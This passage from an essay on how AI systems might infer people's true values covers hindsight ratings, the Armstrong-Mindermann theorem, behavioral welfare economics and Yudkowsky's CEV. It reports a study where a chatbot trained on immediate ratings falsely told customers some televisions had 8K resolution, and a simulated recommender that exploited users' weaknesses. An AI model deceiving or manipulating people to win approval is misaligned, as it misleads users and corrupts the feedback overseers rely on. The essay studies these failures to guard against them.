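hindsight value = the average of U(outcome, θ) over the outcomes a simulator predicts

U measures how good an outcome is for someone with preferences θ. Since θ is the same in both lines, the method replaces the person's predictions and keeps her values, as an idealizer tries to do with B and V. The simulator isn't given the AI's conversation with the rater, so the AI gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome. This removes one source of circularity, in which an AI wins approval by first creating a false belief.

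The researchers trained chatbots to give advice about shopping, restaurants and university courses, with a larger language model playing the customer. In one shopping example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The researchers then ran the shopping task with 200 people.

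| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when people have a clear aim and a false picture of how to achieve it. But the researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and calculated true utility from that requirement and the price. As with Fred's choice between the boxes, nobody had to work out what the participants valued, or whether a belief was part of what they valued.

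Hindsight could reveal somewhat more outside the laboratory, because a person doesn't have to state her aims in advance. Someone who asked for the largest television might see it simulated in her living room and realize that she cares more about the view from the window. She would then be correcting both her own prediction and the idealizer's account of her values.

The father's decision would be harder to simulate. If measles is rare where he lives, one simulated outcome would usually show him a healthy daughter with or without the vaccine. A thousand outcomes would represent the risk better, but someone would have to choose how to present them, and Velleman's two pictures of the same danger show how much presentation can matter. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, long-term consequences. The consequences of the father's choice can also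 change how he judges it. He may be content with having refused if he has since spent ten years among people who distrust doctors, or glad that he agreed if he has spent them among nurses.

To show Ruth what would follow from refusing blood, the simulator would need a position on what happens after death. If her congregation built it, she might see herself die and wake in paradise, whereas a simulator built by an atheist would show her only the funeral. Even if she rated both outcomes honestly by her own values, her apparent wish would depend on who built the simulator.

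## Separating mistakes from values by watching what people choose

In the shopping experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues told each participant what to want from a television. But an AI that helps people with their own lives has to find out what they want, and much of its evidence will be what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can never separate a person's values from their mistakes, however much of it is observed.

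### One habit with two explanations

Suppose a woman takes a homeopathic pill every morning, and it does no more for her health than sugar. She may want to be healthy and wrongly believe that the pill helps. Or she may know that it doesn't help and take it because she enjoys the quiet minute before breakfast.

Say that a healthy day is worth 1 to her and the bother of taking a pill costs her 0.01.

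- If she is mistaken, she thinks the pill raises her chance of a healthy day by 10 percentage points. Taking it seems to her to be worth 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.09.
- If she likes the ritual, she knows the pill adds nothing to her health, but the ritual is worth 0.10 to her. Taking it is worth 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

She takes the pill whether she is mistaken about it or likes the ritual, and because the totals match, she would go to the same trouble to get a refill in both cases. But if an idealizer corrected her factual errors, she would stop in the first case, since the pill is really worth −0.01 to her, and carry on in the second.

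Further observation may not settle whether she takes homeopathic pills because of a false belief or because of what she values. Suppose she reads about a trial in which the pills did no better than sugar, and she stops taking them. She may have lost a false belief, or the article may have spoiled the ritual for her. If she keeps taking them, she may distrust the trial, or she may never have cared about trials. Some of these explanations are more natural than others, but both explanations fit what she does in each case.

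### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects.

- The policy π lists what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise.
- The reward function R represents her values. It gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

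A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the woman's behavior if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. The idealizer wants to repair the faulty parts of p and leave R alone. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the idealizer knows all of π and can therefore predict everything the woman will do.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function, including R.

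So the woman's policy doesn't rule out any values. She might want health, or the ritual, or to be ill, and in each case some planner would have her take the pill. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so under some reward function.

Three of the compatible pairs are so crude that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the woman does and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner p_g always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and −p_g always picks the one with the lowest. The planner p_π, from the proof, ignores rewards.

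| Planner and reward function | What the pair implies about the woman |
|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She values nothing, and takes the pill as a clock strikes the hour |
| (p_g, R_π) | She never makes a mistake, and whatever she does is what she wants |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She is always mistaken, and does whatever she values least |

The third pair works because of a double negative. Taking the pill scores −1 and skipping it scores 0, so a planner that picks the lowest-scoring option takes the pill.

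An AI that acted on the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. The regret of a course of action is the value that the person loses compared with the best course for her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem. Whatever policy π the AI adopts,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

That is, for some reward function, the AI's regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could produce. Suppose the AI must either order more pills or throw them all away, and the right choice is worth 1 to the woman and the wrong one −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. If the AI tosses a coin, the result is worth 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever choice was right. Every reward function is compatible with her behavior, so an AI that has watched her for years but assumes nothing about her can't guarantee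 a better result than tossing a coin.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. They argue that preferring simpler pairs leads to the wrong ones.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
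2. A programmer can write each degenerate pair by taking the policy and adding a few lines. So these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. A realistic account of the woman has to state how far each thing she does falls short of what she wants. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the realistic account is longer.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what is irrational. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the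 same behavior in systematically different ways, so a description of someone's mistakes also contains information about the person who wrote it.

Someone who rejects the third step still can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite. If we take any realistic pair, reverse every score in R, and have the planner aim for what it used to avoid, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly longer. Appealing to evolution doesn't help either. A creature that does whatever it values least need not die out, because natural selection acts on behavior, and the backward woman behaves exactly like the sensible one.

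### What else an observer can use

The theorem is about inference from behavior alone, so it doesn't show that the woman has no values, that every account of her is equally good, or that nobody could find out why she takes the pills.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the person would settle the question. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and call because her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because his confidence suggests he will win. These motives correspond to opposite reward functions. If we could read the program that Alice runs, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%, or that it estimates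 the chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. We could then tell what she wants, as long as we knew that the quantity labeled "chance of winning" really was one, but nobody has such labels for a human brain.

Asking the woman why she takes the pills would be easier, but her answer is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it too. To learn anything from her answer, the observer has to assume that she usually means what she says and has some idea why she does things.

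Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce them from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann compare to David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They also note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, which would be impossible unless people shared many normative assumptions.

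Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think the full list would be far too long to write by hand, and that programmers already add to it without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data.

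In the same paper, Gorman and Armstrong simulate a video recommendation system to show what happens when a designer assumes that what people do shows what they value. A system that knew both what users liked and which tricks worked on them got people to finish about 77% of the videos it chose. One that picked what each user would like best managed about 46%. On the simulation's scale, where 0 means the user would have been equally well off doing something else, the first system left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. But Gorman and Armstrong had written the division between likes and weaknesses into the simulation, and the designer of a real system would have to find it.

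### Whether shared assumptions make the circle harmless

A doctor who thinks homeopathy is a waste of money and a homeopath who sells it both assume that people are not usually trying to fail, and that a sincere answer is evidence of what someone wants. These assumptions are enough to rule out all three degenerate pairs, and they favor neither side. The sorting rule now contains value judgments, but not the one in dispute, so the circularity is harmless for this purpose.

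To confirm that people usually mean what they say, a psychologist would have to compare what people say they want with what they do want, and she would need some other way of knowing what they want. The evidence for the assumption therefore depends on the assumption itself, even if one objects that it is ordinary psychology and not a value judgment. This causes little trouble in practice, since nobody on either side doubts the assumption.

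Shared assumptions help less once only the sensible explanations are left. Suppose the woman says, "They're good for me." The doctor takes this as a medical claim, which is false. The homeopath may take it as a remark about her mornings, which could be true. They can ask her which she meant, but she may never have separated the two. An assumption could settle the matter for her, such as that people take pills for their health, but the doctor and the homeopath might well apply it differently.

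People can also agree on a general rule but disagree about how to apply it. Most would accept, for example, that moral values matter more than tastes. If the woman avoids ordinary medicines because companies test them on animals, one idealizer will call that a moral value and another squeamishness.

When two or three explanations remain, an AI doesn't have to choose between them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the reward functions that still fit the evidence. Everitt's bound makes this approach nearly worthless when every reward function is still possible, but it is sensible when only health and ritual are left. The AI could leave the pills alone and make sure the woman sees a doctor about anything serious, which would serve her fairly well on either explanation.

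### Assuming the goal to find the belief

Economists and AI researchers have studied this problem separately for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, confirms that behavior does not reveal preferences and beliefs together, though it can reveal one if the researcher already knows the other. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so researchers have used the direction of their serves to infer how the players believe each direction affects their chances. More often, economists assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and then infer what people want.

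Either assumption gives a definite explanation of why the woman takes the pills. If she wants only health, she must falsely believe that they work. If she has rational expectations, she knows that they don't, so she must like the ritual. But the researcher has then decided whether she is mistaken before studying her.

A safer approach is to study choices where nobody disputes the person's goal. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from their bets. They assume only that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of a prize to a worse one. If the inferred beliefs differ from the actual frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin call this a "revealed mistake in beliefs".

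An idealizer could let the woman choose between winning $20 if homeopathic pills beat sugar pills in the next trial and winning $20 if they don't. Unless she thinks it disloyal to bet against her pills, her choice shows whether she believes in them, and the doctor and the homeopath could both accept the result. But it doesn't show whether she takes the pills because of that belief. She may believe in them but take them for the ritual, just as Dana believed in deterrence but supported the death penalty for another reason.

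This gap remains even if the observer knows everything about how she reasons. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behavior still leaves part of the reward function open. Give each situation s any number h(s). Then replace the reward r for taking action a with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

where β is how much she values tomorrow compared with today. The change never affects what she does, because each bonus for reaching a situation is paid back on leaving it.

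In the woman's case, let r give her 1 for each healthy day and −0.01 for each pill, and let h be 1 for a healthy day and 0 for a sick one. The reward for being healthy then cancels out, and r′ instead contains an immediate reward of β × 0.10 for taking the pill, because she thinks the pill raises her chance of being healthy tomorrow by 10 percentage points. So a woman who values health and a woman who values taking pills behave identically, even though both plan perfectly and believe the pill works.

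The two women choose differently only once they learn that the pill does nothing. The one who values health then stops taking it, and the other continues. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that reward functions which fit the same behavior can predict different behavior when the consequences of actions change. This makes it hard to predict an informed choice from uninformed ones, but it also suggests changing something about the situation and observing the person's choices again.

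### Testing people by making something fail

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when an intervention can reveal a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but she sometimes misperceives a result. Let μ be an option's real success rate, u the chance that she sees a success as a success, and v the chance that she sees a failure as a success. The rate she experiences is

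ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose that half of the woman's days on the pill are good. She notices all the good days but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. Then ν = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. She will behave exactly like a woman who remembers her days correctly and has good ones 70% of the time, so an observer could only guess from her choices which of the two she is. An observer with a record of her good and bad days could tell them apart, but Biechy and colleagues assume that an AI usually has no such record.

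Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which a user overlooks more of an option's failures the more she believes in it. An observer can detect this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will overlook the failures and keep choosing it. They prove that if the user's initial belief in the option is strong enough, the observer can make the chance of misclassifying her as small as desired with a limited number of failures. The test can fail to detect a bias that doesn't depend on belief. For example, a user who misses some of her successes but sees every failure correctly will respond to a run of failures as an unbiased user would.

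This improves on passive watching, but the experimenter has to know what the user counts as a failure. Counting a headache as a failure again assumes that the user wants health. A woman who takes pills for the ritual will keep taking them however many headaches she has, and the test will classify her as biased.

### Welfare without hidden values

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way around the problem before Armstrong and Mindermann stated it. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they define a person's welfare by what she would choose and don't ask which desires lie behind the choice. Bernheim's reason, given in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is that theories about people's underlying objectives can rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

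A choice situation (X, d) consists of a set of options X and an ancillary condition d. An ancillary condition is a feature that may affect the choice but that the idealizer treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the order of items on a menu. Write C(X, d) for the options that the person would be willing to choose, and G for all the choice situations from which the idealizer takes guidance. Then x is better for the person than y, written x P* y, if and only if

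for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

Under P*, x is better than y for someone who never chooses y when x is available. If a diner takes fruit over cake wherever the cafeteria puts them, fruit is better for him. If he takes whichever is at the front, P* doesn't rank them.

This relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If the person were offered all three, she would have to choose one, but whichever she chose, one of the other two would be better, and she never chooses an option when a better one is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes as many comparisons as possible without overruling a choice in G.

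The theorem about planners isn't a problem here, because all the pairs that fit the woman's behavior produce the same choices and so give the same P*. The idealizer doesn't need to pick one. But as long as G includes everything she does, P* corrects nothing. If she takes the pill every day, then according to P* the pill is better for her than no pill. P* can correct her only if G leaves out some of her choices.

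### Which choices to throw out

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice when the person misperceived her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, predicted the consequences wrongly, or learned from experience more slowly than the information allowed. They define a mistake as a choice made under such conditions that conflicts with choices made under better ones, so the error is in her understanding of the options rather than in what she wanted from them.

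They use evidence other than choices to detect the misunderstanding. In one of their examples, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he was reading in a dark room, or an eye doctor reports that he is blind, we should trust his choice of x, and we can conclude this without knowing anything about x and y. In another example, an American visitor to London looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. He knows which side of the road the British drive on, but he wasn't thinking about it. In simpler cases, a short test of the person's knowledge may be enough.

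The same method works well for the pills. The idealizer asks the woman what they contain and how they did in trials. If she gets this wrong, the idealizer discards her past choices, tells her the facts, and lets her choose again.

| Before she knows | After she knows | Ranking if both choices count | Ranking if only the second counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | No pill | None | No pill is better |
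| Pill | Pill | Pill is better | Pill is better |

Nobody has to decide whether she values health or the ritual. A doctor who despises rituals and a homeopath who loves them could agree on the quiz, and would then have to accept the same answer. This is a clear improvement on inferring her values first, but it requires the idealizer to give up trying to learn why she chooses as she does.

Bernheim and Rangel still need some normative assumptions. The most basic, which few people would dispute, is that an informed choice deserves more respect than an uninformed one. Another concerns the line between an option and an ancillary condition. A woman who takes these pills but refuses identical ones from a plastic bag looks inconsistent if the idealizer treats the glass tube and the Latin label as packaging, but consistent if they are part of what she is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking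 whether a feature belongs to the experience or to the act of choosing. A car stays red if somebody else picks it for you, so its color is part of the option. By that test the glass tube is also part of the option, since she handles it every morning whoever bought it, while the pill's position on a website is not. They accept that analysts will sometimes draw the line differently, and claim only that their framework makes it clear why they disagree.

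The method is weakest where people dispute the facts. Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options by the objective information available to her, so someone has to decide what that information is. For Ruth, who refused a blood transfusion, it would have to include what happens after death, which no quiz can settle.

### An experiment with light bulbs

Economists have used informed choices as a benchmark for public policy. Compact fluorescent bulbs can save buyers money on electricity, but many people still buy incandescent ones. They may not know about the savings, or they may prefer the old bulbs. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried to separate the two explanations with two randomized experiments. The sample was 2,620 survey participants, according to J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox*. The researchers compared the same people's choices before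 and after giving them information, so they didn't have to guess what one person would think from the opinions of another, as political scientists do when they estimate informed opinion from quiz scores.

An example with invented figures shows how such data bear on policy. Suppose a fluorescent bulb costs $2 more than an incandescent one.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extra they would pay for the fluorescent bulb, uninformed | $1.00 | $0 |
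| Extra they would pay, informed | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| With a $1.25 subsidy, uninformed | Buys it, and is $1 better off | Keeps the old bulb |
| With a ban on incandescent bulbs | $1 better off | $1.50 worse off |

Each person's gain or loss is the difference between what the bulb is worth to them, once informed, and its full extra cost of $2. The subsidy corrects Anna's mistake without changing Ben's choice. The ban treats Ben's taste as if it were a mistake too, and he loses more than Anna gains.

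Allcott and Taubinsky reached a similar conclusion from their data. Moderate subsidies may make buyers better off, but lack of information and attention does not by itself justify a ban on incandescent bulbs. Their benchmark allowed for people who know the cost and still want the old bulb. Supporters and opponents of a ban could agree about the arithmetic of an electricity bill, so the rule for separating mistakes from values was fair in that respect. The choice of which facts to give participants is easier to dispute. A lover of incandescent bulbs might also want participants to see the two kinds of light side by side, and an environmentalist might add what power stations emit. The experimenters corrected beliefs about energy costs, so they can show at most what people want once they understand those costs.

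### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think that much of this work rests on a false picture of the mind. They use "preference purification" to mean reconstructing what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that economists who attempt this imagine an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Removing the distortions should then reveal what the agent wants. They object that no psychologist has found such an agent, and that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

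They illustrate the objection with a man named Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows precisely how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health, but that doesn't mean he can work out which matters more. If he can't, he may as well follow the same inclination as Joe and take what is at the front, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

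A well-known experiment raises the same difficulty. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from that whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made an error. The woman who believes that her pills contain medicine is much closer to this customer than to the students with the mugs, because she is wrong about a fact. The objection is therefore strongest against economists who treat every inconsistency as an error, and weakest against an idealizer who corrects only false beliefs.

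Economists and philosophers have answered it in two ways. Bernheim says he needs no inner agent, because he defines welfare by choices and makes no claim about what lies behind them. This is convincing, but if one person valued the mug as both groups of students did, P* would not rank the mug against any sum between $3.12 and $7.12. Infante and colleagues find a criterion that leaves so much unsettled rather unhelpful, although leaving the ranking open seems right when nothing shows which valuation is the mistake.

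Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On Beck's view, a purified preference can be structurally rational without coming from any hidden reasoner. But consistency alone doesn't determine what the purified preference is. A student would be consistent whether she always valued the mug at $3.12 or always valued it at $7.12.

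The objection also raises a problem for the pills example, because the woman's informed wish, like that of the Fred who believed in celestial beings, may depend on who tells her the facts. If she would give up the pills after talking to her doctor but keep them after talking to her sister, the idealizer would have no reason to discard either choice, and P* would not rank giving up the pills against keeping them. The idealizer could ask her which conversation should count, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer would be one more choice, and that giving it a higher status than the others would need its own justification.

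## Letting the corrected person choose how to be corrected

If the woman who takes homeopathic pills chose whether her doctor or her sister should tell her the facts, she would be choosing before anyone had corrected her. Yudkowsky wanted the corrected person to answer this kind of question. His proposal, CEV, would start with a procedure its programmers considered good enough, use it to work out which procedure people would want, and then switch to that one. If all went well, people corrected under a faulty sorting rule would notice the fault and repair it.

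### A first draft that can replace itself

CEV is defined as humanity's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted." The first phrase lets people help decide which parts of themselves count. The AI would check whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve included in his volition before working out what that volition favors. The second phrase lets the procedure rewrite or abolish itself. People might turn out to want a constitution or a legislature, or a program that doesn't consult anyone's volition.

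Yudkowsky admits that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The programmers need a first procedure that is precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complicated questions. He also wanted this procedure to avoid steps that nobody could undo, which is one reason he chose to extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of granting each person's wishes separately. A collective procedure could decide to split into individual ones, but separate individuals could not rewrite the rules between them.

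The AI would work in rounds, as the pediatrician could with the father's beliefs. It would extrapolate people toward wisdom as they define it, ask the wiser versions of them for a new definition, and repeat the process until the definition stopped changing.

But Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to different end points where the answer stops changing, each best by its own standard. The AI could compare these and estimate what humane philosophers would think of them. If several still seemed acceptable, he would settle for any that was a "Nice Place to Live." Al-Qaeda's programmers and an atheist would disagree about which end points qualify. Yudkowsky grants that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference and asks them to choose in good faith. But a sincere atheist may see public evidence as the obvious place to start and not notice that he has made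 a choice.

### Three sources for the procedure

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a theory he had leaned toward, that things are valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value them. He asked what could make one idealization procedure the right one, and considered whether this might depend on the person's actual attitudes, on their idealized attitudes, or not on their attitudes at all.

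If the procedure depends on none of the person's attitudes, the best candidate is to give them full information. This works for Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Full information doesn't settle what to do about Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this, because no fact about the world determines which of her two desires should take priority.

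Carlsmith also doubts that he could trust a version of himself who knew everything. He imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favorite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and who can't explain its appeal. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether this other version of himself has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

An idealizer could instead use whatever procedure the person already endorses. But people can be as torn about procedures as about anything else, and telling them to choose one by using the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system. This option also gives Harriet's wish about her desires authority over the desires themselves, although both are just things she wants. Finally, it treats her present view of the procedure as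 infallible, even though she may reasonably decide that the procedure is at fault once she learns it would remove a value she cherishes.

That suggests using the procedure she would endorse once idealized. But idealizing her already requires a procedure. If it is the same one, the procedure is self-ratifying, meaning that the person it produces would approve of it. Carlsmith objects that this is too easy to achieve. Anyone able to brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. In his milder example, a novel contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who would have called this change a corruption before reading the novel would consider it an insight afterward.

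More checking doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith could have ten copies of himself consider every step for a thousand years, but he sees no reason to stop at those numbers. He concludes that we should treat idealized selves as advisers rather than authorities, and that each person must choose which of them to listen to. That may be good advice for someone thinking about her own life, but it is less useful to a doctor whose patient is unconscious, because the patient can't choose.

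### Two versions of Ruth

Consider two sorting rules for Ruth, the Jehovah's Witness who refused blood in June 2026.

- The evidence rule replaces every belief that lacks public evidence.
- The faith rule protects whatever she believes on faith, and replaces her other beliefs if they lack public evidence.

Before correction, Ruth relies on scripture to learn what God wants and on ordinary evidence for most other things. The evidence rule removes her belief in God, so she no longer consults scripture to learn his wishes. She now thinks she nearly died for a mistake. If the idealizer asks her how to sort a person's beliefs, she has only ordinary evidence to go on, and she recommends the evidence rule.

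The faith rule might correct Ruth about what is in a syringe, but it doesn't change her belief in God. She still believes that God asks people to trust him without proof, so she recommends the faith rule and thinks the other Ruth has lost the most important thing in her life.

Write C(S) for the rule that Ruth would choose after correction by S. Then

C(evidence rule) = evidence rule

C(faith rule) = faith rule

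The Ruth corrected under each rule approves of that rule, so her approval can't decide between them. More rounds of correction won't help, since each Ruth has already stopped changing. The idealizer could instead ask the uncorrected Ruth, which is Carlsmith's second option. She would choose the faith rule, but an atheist would reply that she chooses it only because of the belief in dispute.

The evidence rule passes its own test only if its underlying principle, that people should give up beliefs that lack public evidence, doesn't count as a factual belief. No experiment shows that the principle is true, so if it counts as a belief, the rule removes it and Ruth has no reason to recommend the rule. The rule's defenders can answer that the principle is a standard, which the rule leaves alone. To be consistent, they must also leave alone Ruth's standard that one should trust God's word, but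 that standard makes no difference once she thinks God has never spoken. The result therefore depends on a prior decision about which of her convictions are standards and which are beliefs.

Self-ratification does exclude some rules. If an idealizer replaced Ruth's beliefs with whatever the latest study found, she would soon learn that single studies often mislead, and she would reject the rule. The test is therefore a good way to discard rules but a poor way to choose one. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. He thinks Fred would object, and he says he doesn't base this just on how he imagines the leaves would move. The objection that matters here is from Fred as he is before the procedure starts.

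Some recent work on AI still gives the final word to the person at the end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes among its requirements a measure of reflective endorsement,

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D is how far someone with those preferences supports what happened. This is sensible for a student who hated practicing the piano and is now glad of it. But an AI that had led Ruth out of her faith would score well, and so would one that had kept her in it.

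### Settling down too early

A procedure that runs until the person stops wanting changes may also stop too soon. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, points out that someone who revises her morality until it is consistent uses that morality to judge itself. Her original values are the starting point but play no part in the test for when to stop. A version of CEV that had gone badly wrong would still be coherent and contain no desire for further extrapolation.

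Armstrong also argues that errors make an early stop more likely. His example is a person who values both individual freedom and the preservation of human cultures. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping one makes everything easier. Once she has dropped it, she has little reason to bring it back. If each round of revision had a 2% chance of losing a particular value by mistake, and a lost value never returned, the chance of that value surviving 100 rounds would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

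Armstrong lists several remedies, including making fewer errors, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognize a bad end point. A reader proposed that revision should never make a person's morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had once suggested something similar. Another reader objected that someone who gives up separate moral rules for different races has made her morality simpler and more consistent. Most people would call that change progress, so the idealizer can't treat every lost value as an error and needs some view about which losses are bad.

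### Why people trust their eyes

Philosophers accept similar circularity elsewhere. People check whether eyesight is reliable by measuring things, using instruments and asking others what they see, all of which rely on the senses. William Alston called this epistemic circularity. Nobody could establish the argument's premises without already trusting the senses, even though the premises don't include the conclusion that the senses are reliable. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are reliable. He also saw that a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball with the same kind of argument, by consulting the ball to confirm that its readings are accurate.

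Induction, or reasoning from past cases to future ones, has the same weakness. Unless we already trust induction, its past success doesn't show that it will keep working. Someone who always expects the opposite of what happened before can also defend their method. It has nearly always failed, so by their own reasoning it should succeed next time.

People have better reasons to trust perception than that it supports itself. A Witness and an atheist both look before they cross the road, and neither could do without perception. The senses can also be checked against each other, and those checks could have failed. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and optics explains why. If sight and touch had disagreed about everything, nobody could have relied on both. Alston concluded that it is rational to keep using a well-established way of forming beliefs unless there is good reason to think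 it unreliable. He applied this to Christians' experience of God as well as to the senses. Ruth could use his argument to defend the faith rule, though the atheist's habits of inquiry are well established too.

Nelson Goodman defended a different circle in the 1950s. He said we accept rules of inference because they fit the particular inferences we accept, and accept those inferences because they fit the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we drop whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls used the same method in ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles no longer conflict with her judgments about cases. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) applies a version of this method to language models and finds, in theory and in experiments, that it is associated with greater accuracy.

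Researchers can measure a model's accuracy because many questions have answers that don't depend on the model. On the theory Carlsmith examined, there is no truth about what is valuable for Ruth apart from what the right procedure yields. This means neither of her two rules can be more reliable than the other about what is valuable for her, so Alston's defense doesn't apply to values. Goodman's does, because he asks only that rules and judgments fit together, though both versions of Ruth may meet that standard.

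However, the two rules sort beliefs about facts, and whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's procedure, so one of the rules gets closer to the truth about God. The comparison with perception fails in Ruth's case mainly because she and the atheist have no test for God's existence that both would accept, although they have one for the depth of a river. Showing that there is an independent truth about values wouldn't give them such a test.

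### Waiting for the rules to agree

The choice of starting rule wouldn't matter if every reasonable rule led to the same wishes. Carlsmith thinks some agreement is likely. Few versions of him would end up wanting to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call those things mistakes for him even if his idealized selves disagree about much else. The evidence rule and the faith rule also give the same result for the father's belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism, if he got it from a website and doesn't hold it on faith.

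Nobody knows how far this kind of agreement extends. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* cites several recent simulations that test whether people who each reach reflective equilibrium reach the same one. But Ruth's two end points are both stable, so agreement isn't inevitable.

Agreement among the rules also shows little if the rules are too similar. Ten rules written by people who trust only public evidence would all imply that Ruth wants the blood, while ten written by elders of her congregation would all imply that she doesn't. Someone has to decide which rules to try. Even a wide range of rules might agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith worries that a seductive idea could win over every version of him on the way to full information, and that they would all agree because of it.

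### Making only the shared corrections

A more cautious idealizer could replace a belief only if every reasonable starting rule would replace it. The table applies this test to the two rules.

| Belief | Evidence rule | Faith rule | Shared corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism (the father, from a website) | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| This syringe contains no blood product (Ruth, mistakenly) | Replace | Replace | Replace |
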